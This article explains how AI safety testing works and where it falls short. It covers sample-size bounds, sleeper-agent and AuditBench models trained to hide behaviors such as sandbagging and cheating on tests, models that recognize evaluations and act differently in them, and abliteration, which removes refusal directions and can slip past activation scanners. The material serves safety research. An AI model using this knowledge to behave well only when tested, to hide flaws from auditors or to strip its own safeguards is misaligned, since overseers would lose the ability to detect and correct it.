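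In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive. At one temperature setting, the search proved a risk of at least 6 in 10 million. With the same amount of computing, ordinary sampling found no failures and gave an upper bound of 4.9%. The true risk could be anywhere between these bounds, so the results prove that the model can fail but not that failures are rare. The proof also depends on the definition of harm, which in this test covered any answer containing any of three chemical names, even if the rest of the answer was general information.

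### Tasks with several steps

An agent may have to succeed at several steps before it does damage, and testers often check the steps separately. In a published evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, each model failed all 40 runs, ten at each of four steps in a task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how many attempts the agent could make once deployed before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%.

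The number of attempts that the 40 runs cover depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. At 97.5% confidence, the runs cover at least 169 attempts if the agent has to start over each time, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has completed. With B attempts and a small success probability p at each of k steps, the overall risk is about B × p^k in the first case and (Bp)^k / k! in the second, which grows much faster with B.

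An email agent that saves notes between sessions is closer to the second case. It might find a confidential file on Monday, copy it on Tuesday to a place the mail tool can reach, and send it on Wednesday.

Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to complete a step in use than it was in the tests, whatever it has done before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests don't check this. Testers start the agent at each step, but an agent that got there on its own may have learned something useful on the way.

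### Where the assumptions fail

Test suites often break the assumption of independence because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, a suite of 520 prompts is equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound after a perfect score rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

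The test prompts should also resemble what the agent will receive, and often they don't. Kaur used one measure of text similarity and found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The real messages were mostly ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Still, a perfect score is evidence only about the kinds of requests in the suite. If all 520 of the engineer's requests are one-line commands to mail a stranger, the 0.57% applies only to commands like those.

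Scoring can also make a count unreliable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) ran 50 harmful requests 100 times each and scored the same answers with three judges. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases found at least one successful attack for every request, while the other two did so for 80% and 50%. Some of the answers the first judge counted as successful were gibberish that lacked a refusal phrase. In Larsen's study, two language models acting as judges agreed on 89.1% of responses, and one of them sometimes gave different verdicts on identical text.

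A judge that misses failures weakens the bound. If it catches only half of them, 520 passes support a bound of about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. A simple program can score the email rule, but for "do not embarrass a customer", the judge's error rate could easily exceed the change the company is trying to detect.

A count of refusals can be wrong if the software mistakes technical failures for refusals. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused 42% of the time, but the software had counted failures of Anthropic's overloaded servers as refusals. The final version withdraws the figure. In an email test, a script that records only whether a message was sent could likewise count a crash of the mail tool as a refusal.

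All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not hold if the agent recognizes tests. Adding more tests doesn't solve this, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves when tested.

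## Tests on models with planted hidden behavior

The email agent might refuse every request in a large test suite and still send mail to outsiders when a message claims to come from the legal department. To measure how often auditors catch flaws like this, researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the auditors find it. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they can tell when auditors miss it, which nobody can do with an ordinary model.

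### Sleeper agents and auditing games

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The backdoors survived later safety training, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have concluded that the models were safe.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up a game in which human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it. In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did badly on tests. Auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify which ones were underperforming on purpose.

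Games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents but used the same single model as Marks. In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released a much larger set of models in *AuditBench* so that researchers could compare auditing tools.

### How AuditBench works

AuditBench has 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B and playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

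Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior, and these models learned to behave as the documents described.

At this stage many of the models would describe their behavior when asked, which made them too easy to audit. The researchers therefore collected confessions with an automated attacker, had another model rewrite the replies without the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. Half of the models got only this training, while the other half got a method called KTO, which also penalized the original confessions and suppressed them more effectively. The combinations of fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting them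 and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The audit succeeded if a judging model rated any of them correct. The researchers ran 16 audits for each pairing of model and tool.

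| Tool added to plain chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User messages in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. It can also write the user's next message, which sometimes exposes the kind of conversation it saw in training. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. When the auditor wrote every prompt itself, these techniques did no better than plain chat. In the batch versions, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the tool returned all the results. Part of the difference is that the auditor never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

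These success rates don't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behavior, and auditors are not penalized for submitting nine wrong guesses along with a right one. A company that received ten suspicions about its agent would have to investigate all of them.

A mistake in the training data also caused some models to continue past their own answer and write the user's reply. The researchers noticed this when they scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behavior. It occurred in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with KTO models. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. Even in a benchmark like this one, researchers know the truth only about the behavior they meant to plant.

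### The effect of how the behavior was planted

The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents without KTO, the easiest group, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations with KTO. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chat on that harder group, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Batch text completion leads mostly because of its results on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of audits. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 may well reproduce something like them when it continues raw text. The tool may therefore be good at recovering training material, which wouldn't help find a behavior that nobody had described in writing.

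The five tools that read or change a model's internals had mixed effects on success rates. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations without KTO, and lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on KTO models.

Tools with access to the model's internals did help in some cases. One behavior was skepticism toward AI regulation, which appeared only when users discussed specific legislation. In the easiest group, plain chat found it in 1 of 16 audits. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labeled features, raised that to 8 of 16 by showing features related to regulation. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14 of 16. But batch prefilling and batch text completion each reached 15 of 16 without access to internals.

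Steering toward honesty, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, did the most harm. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false admissions. In another case, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, because the target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for cheating.

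*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise reports that activation oracles have not clearly helped the agents that use them. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence.

AuditBench leaves open whether some models were easier to audit only because they showed their behavior more strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They used seven methods to train 61 small models to show harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until nearly all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

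The training method still greatly affected the results of four tools that read or change a model's internals. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by imitating another model's answers. Among the directly trained models, the rate was only 10.8% when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. Partly for this reason, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) questions whether tools that help with planted behaviors also help with natural ones.

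The tools generally worked best when they could compare the altered model with the original. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference for such a comparison. But a company that wants to know whether an update has weakened a rule can keep the previous version as a reference. The models in this study had only about a billion parameters, though, and their quirks were unrelated to safety.

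### Looking for a rule that has a name

Checking the email rule is easier than auditing an AuditBench model, because the company knows which action the rule forbids and can ask the agent to do it. The AuditBench auditor had to guess which of many possible behaviors to look for, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing agents often failed at that step even when they had relevant evidence. So neither 35.5% nor 58.0% is an estimate of how often a company would notice that its email rule was missing.

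But the company can know the rule without knowing when the agent will break it. The AuditBench model that favored Anthropic's researchers treated everyone else normally. An email agent could have a similar exception for messages from the legal department, and testing it with a thousand requests from other people would not reveal it. Training can also stop an agent from confessing to a behavior without removing the behavior, which is another reason not to rely on the agent's own account.

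The results also matter for the earlier idea of trying out a company's tests on a copy of the agent without the rule. If the training method affects how hard a failure is to find, one copy isn't enough. The company would learn more from several copies trained in different ways, including one that breaks the rule only in narrow circumstances.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test for this situation, in which the auditor can name the behavior but doesn't know what triggers it. The auditor takes a copy of the model and trains it briefly on blatant examples of the behavior, updating only a small random share of the parameters. A model that already has the behavior hidden somewhere should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. To measure this, the auditor calculates

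R = e(limited training) / e(full training)

Here e is a judging model's score for how strongly the trained copy shows the behavior on new prompts. The auditor then compares R with the result for a model believed to be clean, or for a behavior the model is believed not to have. If the share of parameters is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behavior and the difference disappears.

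In the main experiment, Kane and colleagues trained five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard attacks, with 100 answers each, did not distinguish these models from clean ones. Training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples that didn't mention the trigger distinguished all five from their clean counterparts.

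The method also worked on seven AuditBench models, although the researchers had selected models that showed their planted behavior clearly. It gave a sensible result for an unplanted flaw in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. With 5% of the parameters included, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier large-scale search had failed to elicit.

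A company could try the same thing with examples of its agent emailing outsiders and use the previous version for comparison. It would need a version it trusted and permission to fine-tune the model. Kane and colleagues did not test whether the method can detect weakened refusals, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Models that recognize tests

The trigger for a behavior can also be that the model is not being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell evaluation from real use. This definition does not cover whether the model would think about the difference without being asked, or act on it.

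Their benchmark contains 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether somebody needed the result or was scoring it. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation. The researchers calculate the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

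The twelve models tested scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. In an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.95 for agents' transcripts, so agents may recognize tests especially easily.

Some of this ability could be superficial. Most of the evaluation transcripts were chats, often with short exam-like questions, while the real sessions included many long coding projects. A model could do fairly well by recognizing exam questions, which wouldn't help it spot a realistic test of an email agent. The results also depended on which model wrote the transcript, and every judge rated one Claude model's sessions as the most like real use. Li and colleagues treat their measure as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer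 honestly.

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests for scheming. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that it hasn't recognized one. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, and Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview on the possibility that a model recognizes a test without saying so.

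Recognizing a test can affect a model's behavior. Li and colleagues list several experiments in which researchers strengthened or removed activity associated with test awareness and the model's safety-related behavior changed, including one in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may do something harmful in a simulation after recognizing that nobody can get hurt.

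### A theorem about finite tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalized the worry about test recognition as a theorem on what the paper calls the Alignment Verifiability Problem. For the email rule, the problem is whether a set of tests can distinguish a model that never sends mail to outsiders from one that follows the rule only when something in its context suggests a test, such as addresses that all end in "example.com".

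Let π_θ(a | h, z) be the probability that model θ takes action a, given the conversation so far, h, and any sign of testing, z. The theorem has three premises:

1. The tester observes only a finite set of possible interactions, H_E.
2. The models under consideration include some whose behavior can depend on z.
3. Two different models act identically throughout H_E but differently somewhere outside it.

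The proof writes out the probability of a complete test transcript. With a sum over the possible signs, it is

P_θ(transcript) = Σ_z P(z | E) × Π_i P(o_i | h_{i−1}) × π_θ(a_i | h_{i−1}, o_i, z)

E is the test, o_i is the tester's i-th message and a_i is the model's reply. The first two factors depend only on the test. By the third premise, the last factor is the same for both models. Both models therefore produce each possible transcript with the same probability, so no way of scoring the transcripts can distinguish the models, however often the tester repeats the test.

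The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the third premise. If two models agree on everything in the test, the test can't separate them, even if neither can recognize a test. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such pairs exist simply because tests are finite. Test recognition matters because it could plausibly let a model behave well throughout a large test suite and badly in use.

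In a simulation from the paper, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Every test layout has guardrails by the bridge. One agent always tries to avoid lava, while the other takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In the simulated real world, where only half of the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

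The second premise also holds for real language models. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on about 1,500 examples to output the label "REFUSE" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "COMPLY" when it announced deployment. On new requests with the same two prompts, the model chose the right label every time. This shows that the switch is easy to train, but not that it would develop by itself. The model also produced only labels, not real answers.

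The switch depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researcher paraphrased the two prompts, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. In 1,440 cases with a paraphrased deployment prompt, it output "COMPLY" once. A tester whose wording differed slightly from the real system prompt would almost never have seen what this model did in deployment. This is a good reason to test an agent with exactly the prompt, tools and files it will have in deployment.

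### Getting around the theorem

The theorem rules out identifying a model uniquely from its behavior in a limited set of tests. But a company only needs to know that outside mail will be rare in use, not what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The earlier sample-size calculations apply if the tests are a random sample of real sessions and the model can't recognize them as tests.

Santos-Grueiro gives a formula for how much concealment helps:

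V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest possible difference between an action's probability in tests and its probability in use. I measures how much the context reveals about whether the agent is being tested or used, assuming that both are equally likely beforehand. It is 0 if the context reveals nothing and about 0.69 if the context reveals the answer with certainty. If I is 0.005, the agent's rate of emailing outsiders can differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and use. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than one point requires a value of I of at most 0.00005, and confirming such a low value would take a lot of testing.

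Current tests fall far short of that. An AUROC of 0.89 means that some cutoff score flags evaluations at least 53 percentage points more often than real sessions. A model that used this cutoff and broke the rule whenever it saw no sign of a test would break it at least 53 points more often in real use than in tests. Li and colleagues did not measure whether any model acts this way, so this gap is only what the ability would allow.

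Developers can make tests more realistic by starting from real sessions. In 2025, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write it. A company could do the same with its email agent's logs, stopping each session just before the agent sends something. But the earlier replies still come from a different model. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages, the judges' scores still varied with the model that had written the original.

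Monitoring the agent in use is another way to avoid relying on the first premise, because the company observes the sessions that its tests left out. For the email rule, a program can check the logs for violations, but it finds one only after the agent has sent the email.

Santos-Grueiro favors evidence from inside the model. Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, and a tester who records activations as well as answers might see the difference. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can do this reliably, and AuditBench gives little reason to think they can. The theorem covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, so it doesn't apply to the limited training that Kane and colleagues use. Their method separated models that ten ordinary attacks had not.

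The remaining risk depends on how the model came to break the rule. An update that weakens the email rule by accident is as likely to affect the test cases as any others, so ordinary tests will often reveal it. The risk is greater when developers keep changing an agent until it passes the same tests, because they may select a version that behaves well only on those tests. It is greatest when someone wants to hide the flaw, because cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of models can plant backdoors that no practical test will find.

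## Refusal directions and other internal markers of safety training

Some researchers measure a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. If safety training left a recognizable pattern there, a company could check a model for it in under a minute, without reading any replies. The pattern researchers have studied most is the refusal direction.

### How to compute a refusal direction

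A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. Each list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number, and prompts that the model processes in similar ways give nearby points.

To find a refusal direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The researcher records the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token before the answer begins, and subtracts one average from the other:

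r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The result is an arrow from the harmless group to the harmful one. Scaling it to a length of 1 gives r̂. The projection of an activation onto r̂ is its position along that arrow, and it makes it possible to measure how far apart the two groups are:

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the harmful and harmless prompts, and σ is the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread within each group. Researchers compare the directions of two models using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For directions of length 1, it is the sum of the products of matching entries.

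Suppose a model had only two numbers per token. Two harmful prompts give (3, 4.5) and (5, 5.5), and two harmless ones give (0, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful prompts have projections of 5.4 and 7.4, and the harmless ones 0.4 and 2.4. The group averages are 5 apart and the standard deviation in each group is 1, so the separation is 5 standard deviations.

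Suppose an update changes the weights, and the averages for the same four prompts now differ by (4.5, 0), again with a standard deviation of 1. The separation is 4.5, only 10% lower than before. But the new direction is (1, 0), and its similarity to the old one is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. A check of separation alone would show little change, although the model now separates the prompts along a quite different direction. Neither number measures how many requests the model refuses.

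### The 2024 discovery

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed such directions for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to calculate a candidate direction at every layer and at several token positions. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusals on separate prompts with little change to other behavior.

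To show that the direction affects refusal, they removed it from the model's activations at every layer:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In this formula, x is an activation, and the subtracted term is the part of x that lies along r̂. Removing the direction reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B refused from 95% to 1%. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

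An equivalent edit to the weights, called abliteration, makes the removal permanent. The edit barely affects most of a model's other abilities. Edited models lost less than 1% on average on general benchmarks, excluding one about truthfulness.

Arditi and colleagues warned that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They also examined four base models, which are trained on general text but not yet trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. On harmful prompts, the base models' activations already pointed along the refusal direction of the matching chat model. Safety training therefore seems to use a direction that already exists, so finding that direction in a model doesn't prove that the model had safety training.

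### More than one direction

Later research found that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. Adding a direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without affecting its answers to harmless ones. They found cones of directions that meet these conditions, as well as separate directions that control refusal independently. Two directions at right angles can still interact in later layers, so the researchers tested independence by changing one direction and measuring the effect on the other.

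*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal directions for 11 categories of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical similarity between two of these directions was only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them increased refusals in much the same way, including refusals of harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

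Removing a direction had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds nearly disappeared, but refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained for four categories unrelated to safety.

Recognizing a harmful request is also different from refusing it. *Minionese*, a 2026 study of safety across languages, summarizes a finding by Zhao and colleagues of one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. According to *Minionese*, a model may still represent a request as harmful during a jailbreak, an attack that gets it to answer anyway. A marker computed from harmful and harmless prompts may therefore measure recognition, which is of little use if the model still helps.

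### A scanner for altered models

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a count of 8,608 repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that contain downloadable models with modified safety training. Such models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, while the originals complied with 19%.

Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a scanner to detect internal markers of safety training. It covers three concepts (harmful content, attempts to override instructions, and requests a model should refuse) and uses 16 pairs of prompts for each. The prompts in a pair have similar wording. For example, one is about building an explosive device at home and the other is about building a birdhouse. The scanner tests layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and selects the one that best separates the two kinds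 of prompts.

The first check uses the lowest of the three separations. A model passes if this separation is above 3.5 standard deviations, gets a warning if it is between 2.0 and 3.5, and is rated critical if it is below 2.0. The second check compares the model with a clean copy of the model it is claimed to be. The cosine similarity of their directions must be above 0.8, and their separations must differ by less than 20%.

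A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-center GPU. In an earlier test, storing a model's weights at lower precision changed its separation by at most 4.4%. The scanner may therefore recognize a compressed copy of a model even though the copy's weight hash differs from the original's.

Messenger tested 14 models and also gave each one 20 harmful requests. The table shows each model's separation for harmful content, with its 95% confidence interval, and the share of harmful requests it complied with. "Instruction-tuned" models are the developers' ordinary chat versions, and "uncensored" models have had fine-tuning intended to stop them from refusing.

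| Model | Type | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction-tuned | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruction-tuned | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Instruction-tuned | 4.80 | 2.87–8.01 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruction-tuned | 4.55 | 3.23–6.70 | 57% |
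| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Instruction-tuned | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| DarkIdol (Llama 3.1 8B) | Uncensored | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Uncensored | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | Uncensored | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
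| Llama 3.2 3B | Base | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | 88% |

Models with greater separation tended to comply less. The correlation was −0.55 (p = 0.043), so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. With only 14 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.02. When Messenger used only the models' ranks, the correlation was −0.42 and no longer statistically significant.

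Messenger had set the scanner's thresholds using these same 14 models. To test how well the thresholds generalize, Messenger recalculated them 14 times, each time leaving out one model and then classifying it. The result matched the model's expected rating in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with the 7 that would have matched if every model had been rated a pass.

Messenger argues that two of the four errors were faults in the expected ratings. That seems fair, since Mistral was expected to pass but complied with 95% of the harmful requests, and the abliterated Llama model was expected to get only a warning but complied with 93%. The other two errors were real false passes, since the abliterated Gemma model and DarkIdol complied with nearly every request.

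The confidence intervals are also wide compared with the gap between the rating thresholds. They show how much the separation varies when the 16 pairs are resampled, and their median width across all models and concepts was 3.4 standard deviations, while the thresholds for a pass and a critical rating are only 1.5 apart. The estimates for the higher-scoring models also tend to be too high, because the scanner picks a direction that fits the same prompts it then measures. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval, but then only two of the seven instruction-tuned models would pass on harmful content, and Gemma 2 9B, which complied least, would get a warning.

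The compliance figures also have errors. Messenger counted refusals by searching for typical phrases in the first 250 characters of each answer, and by this measure the unaltered Llama 3.1 8B complied with 57% of harmful requests. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) judged answers with a safety classifier and found that the same model refused 98.2% of 550 harmful instructions. The two studies used different requests, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

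Even so, the 20 requests distinguished the groups better than the scanner did. All the abliterated, uncensored and base models complied with at least 75% of them, and all the instruction-tuned models except Mistral complied with at most 57%. Running the requests took two to three minutes per model. A scan could still be worthwhile for a model that someone has trained to refuse well-known test prompts, but the study didn't include such a model.

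### Four kinds of modification

Messenger sorts the altered models into four classes according to what happened to their activations.

The first class covers models without safety training, including base models and the Dolphin series. All four in the main set had a separation below 1.4, and the first check caught them. But the scanner passed a base version of Gemma 2 9B, listed in the study's appendix with a separation of 5.29, higher than the instruction-tuned version's 4.66. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B got only a warning. Every model in this class that was rated critical came from the Llama family, so the low scores may be due more to traits of Llama models than to missing safety training.

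The second class is standard abliteration. In the abliterated Llama model, separation fell from 5.67 to 3.33 and similarity to the clean model's direction was 0.55, so both checks flagged it. But only the harmful-content prompts revealed the problem. On the prompts meant to measure "refusal capability", the model's separation was 5.96, well above the passing threshold.

The third class is a form of abliteration that rotates the direction without bringing the two groups of prompts closer together. The abliterated Gemma model's creator reported that the usual edit didn't work well on Gemma 2 and used a variant. The resulting model complied with all 20 harmful requests, yet its separation was 4.54, almost the same as the original's. The two models' separations were also nearly identical at the other layers, so measuring there didn't help.

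The fourth class is fine-tuning that changes behavior but leaves the marker in place. DarkIdol's separation was 5.45, and it was at least 4.01 at every layer Messenger tried. The model fully complied with 19 of the 20 harmful requests, and Messenger seems to have counted a partial answer to the last one as half, since the reported compliance rate is 97%. Messenger reports that the model's refusal direction is also intact, although the comparison table gives no similarity figure for it, and concludes that neither check can detect this kind of change.

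Nobody has established how DarkIdol's fine-tuning worked. One possibility Messenger suggests is that it altered only the last steps, in which the model selects output words. DarkIdol might then still detect harmful requests but answer them, which would fit Zhao's distinction between harmfulness and refusal.

### Does the second check catch the Gemma model?

Messenger says that the second check catches the abliterated Gemma model, but the reported numbers don't support this. At the selected layer, the model's direction has a similarity of 0.83 to the clean model's, above the stated minimum of 0.8. Its separation is 4.01, about 15% below the clean model's 4.70, and the stated limit is a 20% difference. The model therefore meets both criteria, but the study's table marks it as having failed.

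The text instead attributes the failure to similarity below 0.8 at most layers, and as low as 0.70 at one. It is hard to see how most layers could be "well below" 0.80, as Messenger puts it, when the average is 0.84. The stated rule also applies to a single layer. A stricter rule that failed models with similarity below 0.8 at any layer would catch the Gemma model, but might also fail many harmless updates.

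The study can't settle that, because it compared a clean model's direction only with itself, which gave a similarity of 1.00. An update that made a model better at arithmetic might also lower the similarity to 0.83. Someone would need to measure the similarity after a range of harmless updates before choosing a limit. With the stated limits, a model that complied with every harmful request passes both checks.

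### If the marker is missing

A missing marker does not always mean that the constraint is gone. Both are missing in the Llama base models and the Dolphin models, but other research has produced models that keep refusing without the usual marker.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) proposes that abliteration works because ordinary refusals are short and all alike. The researchers fine-tuned models to give longer refusals that begin with a neutral overview of the topic and end with an ethical reason. They then abliterated the models and measured how often the models still refused harmful requests.

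| Model with longer refusals | Refusals before abliteration | Refusals after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 96.7% |

A check for the removed direction would raise a false alarm about all three models, since most of the constraint is still there.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to have such backups. The researchers disable every refusal mechanism they have identified in a model and train it to refuse anyway, so it has to learn a new one. *INSEP* (2026) proposes making the refusal direction inseparable as a defense against abliteration. If methods like these become common, a scanner that looks for one clean direction could raise false alarms about the models that are hardest to abliterate.

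Written text can also make up for a missing direction. Arditi and colleagues gave abliterated models harmful requests with and without the default system prompt. With Llama 2's default prompt, which contains explicit safety instructions, the abliterated Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of requests, compared with 62.9% without it. For the 7B version, the figures were 22.6% and 79.9%. The same prompt hardly helped an abliterated Qwen 7B, which still gave harmful answers to 75.5% of requests. So an evaluator can't tell from a missing marker how an agent will behave with its actual system prompt.

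### If the marker is present

Conversely, the marker can be present when the constraint is not intact, as in DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma model. It can also be present before any safety training, as the passing score of Gemma's base version shows.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, studied base models in more detail, looking for refusal circuits, which are small groups of neurons that can produce refusals by themselves. Their program learns which neurons to include in the circuit. Those neurons alone must produce refusals to harmful requests, the rest of the model must answer the same requests, and a penalty keeps the circuit small. They found a circuit in each of the three base models they tried, and each circuit contained less than 1% of its model's parameters.

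| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Refused by the circuit alone | Refused without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 100% | 0% |

These requests were all harmful, so a circuit that refused everything would also score 100%. Removing the circuits gives stronger evidence. On a different benchmark, the models gave harmful answers to 33–48% of requests with their circuits and 88–91% without them. Removing the same number of random neurons had much less effect.

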